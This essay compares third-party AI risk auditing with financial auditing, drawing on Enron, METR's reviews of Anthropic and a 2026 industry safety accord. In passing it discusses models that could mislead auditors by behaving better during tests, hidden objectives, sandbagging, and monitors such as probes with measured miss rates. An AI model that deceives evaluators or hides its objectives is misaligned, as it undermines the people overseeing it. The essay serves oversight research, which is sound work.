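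Arthur Andersen staff destroyed documents about the firm's audit of Enron, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had almost ceased to exist. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most other services to the listed companies they audit. Companies still pay their own auditors, but the Act put a committee of the board, instead of the managers, in charge of hiring them. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms.

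### Generating facts and analysing evidence

A commenter compared AI assessors to Andersen in reply to a post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. An assessor may find it can't risk upsetting a company whose cooperation it needs. Shlegeris agreed that this is concerning, but said Redwood doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers.

The post separates two jobs that are both called third-party risk assessment. The first is fact generation, such as testing whether a model has dangerous abilities or trying to break into a company's systems. The second is evidence analysis, which means working out what the known facts imply about risk. Shlegeris thinks the jobs may need very different skills. Third parties will probably have to generate only a small share of the relevant facts, with the company reporting the rest. Whoever judges the overall risk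 will be several steps away from any single fact, so there is little to gain from having them work for the same organisation as the people who test the company's security.

Shlegeris also asks whether a report's conclusion depends on facts the report doesn't state, and provisionally calls such dependence "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. If an assessor writes that a model failed all forty tests, readers have to trust the assessor, but they are told the fact. If the assessor uses private facts to conclude that things look fine, readers get only the conclusion. By this test, a producer who hands over the label "medical emergency" and withholds the twenty texts is laundering evidence. The withheld facts may be the company's or the assessor's own, such as private test questions.

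When a company withholds information, the assessor can make its best guess or assume the worst. Guessing means that a company with something to hide does better by keeping quiet. If the assessor assumes the worst, its ratings may be wrong, and people inside the company will know. According to Shlegeris, the website AI Lab Watch initially rated Google's security poorly because Google had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff found the site less credible as a result.

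Accountants can also refuse to give a conclusion. The Indian standard requires an auditor to do this or withdraw from the job when they can't get enough evidence and a qualified conclusion wouldn't be adequate for the users. This avoids both problems, but it puts pressure only on a company that needs the auditor's conclusion. A company with publicly traded shares generally needs audited accounts, but an AI developer in a voluntary scheme may lose little if the auditor gives no conclusion.

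### Audits that combine both jobs

Shlegeris finds it odd that well-known papers on AI auditing treat the two jobs as one, and gives *Frontier AI Auditing* as an example. In it, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors verify leading developers' safety and security claims, and also evaluate the developers' systems and practices against standards. The auditors would have deep access to confidential information, including model internals, training processes and interviews with staff. They would choose their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming the company's.

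Accounting practice is closer to this proposal. Financial auditors mostly examine records the company made, but they also count stock, ask banks to confirm balances and redo calculations. They can hire experts for skills they lack. Brundage and colleagues similarly allow auditors to subcontract or form consortia, so the disagreement with Shlegeris is smaller than it first appears.

An auditor who only analyses interpretability evidence that others produced seems to be in a weak position. If many explanations fit a company's model, the company may give the auditor the one that suits it. The auditor needs to produce at least the evidence that could contradict that explanation, or hire somebody who can.

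Brundage and colleagues also want audits to state how much confidence readers can have in the conclusions. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the audit involves | Whether it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors mainly assess a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them | Yes, it matches the best practice at the start of 2026 |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | Yes, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
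| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted and cover the company's systems and processes more fully | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet |

A level describes the audit, not the company's safety, so an AAL-2 audit could find that a company is dangerous. Accountants make a similar distinction between "reasonable" and "limited" assurance. AAL-4 concerns deception by the company, so an auditor who had ruled that out would still have to consider whether a model had misled both the auditor and the company, for instance by behaving better during tests.

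Many of the other recommendations resemble the rules that followed Enron. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between jobs at AI companies and audit firms, and work under standard terms so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient auditor. A body modelled on the PCAOB would oversee them. Brundage and colleagues also recommend exploring alternatives to companies paying their own auditors. Because an AI system can change within days, auditors would state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings would lapse automatically when those conditions change.

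### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on its own risks. In 2025, Anthropic published a report concluding that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible, and METR broadly agreed. Shlegeris classifies this review as pure evidence analysis, with conclusions that rest partly on Anthropic's secrets.

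A later case shows how METR handles such secrets. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automating research and development. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evidence includes material from its previous review:

- a version of the reviewed report with five passages that the public version leaves out;
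- a draft of an internal review of that report;
- answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR tries to mark every conclusion that depends on evidence the public can't see, so that readers can tell which ones they have to take on trust. When METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, it updated its review to cover the likely changes. It promised to update the review again if anything in the revised report materially affected its opinions.

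This evidence is useful but not especially strong by the standards of accounting. Answers to questions are a form of inquiry, and Anthropic's own staff wrote both the report and the internal review. The review may be frank, but a financial auditor couldn't assume that the employees who wrote it were more objective than the people they were reviewing. METR would have stronger evidence if it had run some of the tests itself.

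METR did more of this in a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR stated that no redacted information from the companies was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Such a statement is a simple remedy for much of the problem Shlegeris describes, and a producer of explanations could add one to a handoff.

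Anthropic has since gone further and started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, as *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, but evaluators can see this material and then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also thinks evaluators should have no shares in the company they evaluate.

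Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR staff who deal with Anthropic would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

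The point about authority seems the most serious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away. The social ties matter too, though they don't show that METR's conclusions are wrong. Interpretability is a small field, and almost everyone with the right expertise knows people at the companies.

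Another difficulty is that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they audit, but a regulator inspects the auditors.

### What companies have agreed to by December 2026

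On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a safety accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies would set up strong internal controls and bring in an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the reports. The accord is voluntary, although according to its text it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

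The companies, which are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed on dates in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
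| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check whether the company is complying |

The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. It also leaves open who can be an auditor and what independence requires, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai warns in particular about a firm that audits controls it helped a company design, which is roughly what Andersen did with Enron's partnerships. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

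None of these commitments calls for interpretability evidence. The closest any comes is a passage in the White House statement, quoted in a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post published as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. It describes controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" so that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. A company could use probes for this, or just have another model read its agents' actions. The EU AI Act's documentation requirement, which Mahale studied, comes a little closer to calling for interpretability evidence.

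### How far the comparison with accounting goes

The accord calls for auditors to assess whether internal controls work. For some interpretability tools, they could do this in much the same way as accountants do. For example, if a company uses a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, the probe is a control. The auditor can collect its own harmful and harmless requests, run the probe on them and count the errors.

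Accountants begin an audit with risk assessment, in which they look for the parts of the accounts most likely to be wrong. This evidence is too weak to support an opinion by itself, so they then run further tests on those parts. An auditor of an AI model could use an SAE label or an NLA description in the same way, to decide what to ask the model.

The comparison is much weaker for a claim such as "this model has no hidden objective". Under ISAE 3000, an auditor shouldn't take a job without suitable criteria, which have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Accounting standards supply such criteria for a pension estimate. Interpretability researchers have no agreed test for when an explanation is faithful enough, and Méloux and colleagues found that many incompatible explanations can pass the field's tests. The eight requirements for auditing a model's internals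 might become criteria, but current methods fail two of them.

Accountants also have a rule of thumb that an error matters if it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Nobody has worked out an equivalent rule for explanations of AI models. If an explanation accounts for 80% of a model's behaviour, the other 20% might be harmless noise or might include the behaviour an auditor was hired to find.

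Methods for analyzing AI models are also less settled than accounting methods. An auditor who recalculates depreciation from the same records and rules should get the company's figure. Mahale found that circuit analyses with different published settings often disagree, so an auditor who gets a different circuit from the company's doesn't know whether the company made a mistake. The models also keep changing, whereas annual accounts describe a year that is already over. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

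The audit risk model has the same problem. No one knows the inherent risk of a hidden objective in a new model. Detection risk can be measured only on models with planted faults, where it is high. With the best tool in AuditBench, the agent missed 42% of the planted behaviours. If the chance that a fault reached the auditor were 40%, as in the pension example, the audit risk would be about 17%. With the average success rate on the hardest targets, it would be about 31%. Real faults might be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

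These figures also ignore false accusations. Accountants leave them out of audit risk because a company whose accounts are correct can usually produce the records to prove it, which ordinarily makes false accusations rare. They may be common in audits of AI models, as they were at first in the sandbagging game. A company has no obvious way to prove that its model isn't hiding something, so an auditor of AI models would need to measure false accusations too.

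An accountant who signs a careless opinion can face lawsuits, fines and the loss of a licence. AI auditors have no comparable licence, which is why Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme and a body that can revoke accreditation. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided that it doesn't leave a gap in liability. Such protection would be hard to design for interpretability. A court can judge whether an accountant was negligent by comparing the work with what a competent accountant would have done, but interpretability researchers don't yet agree on what competent work looks like. Until they do, an auditor who followed the accountants' rules could report on a company's probes, but would probably have to decline to give an opinion on whether its model has a hidden objective.
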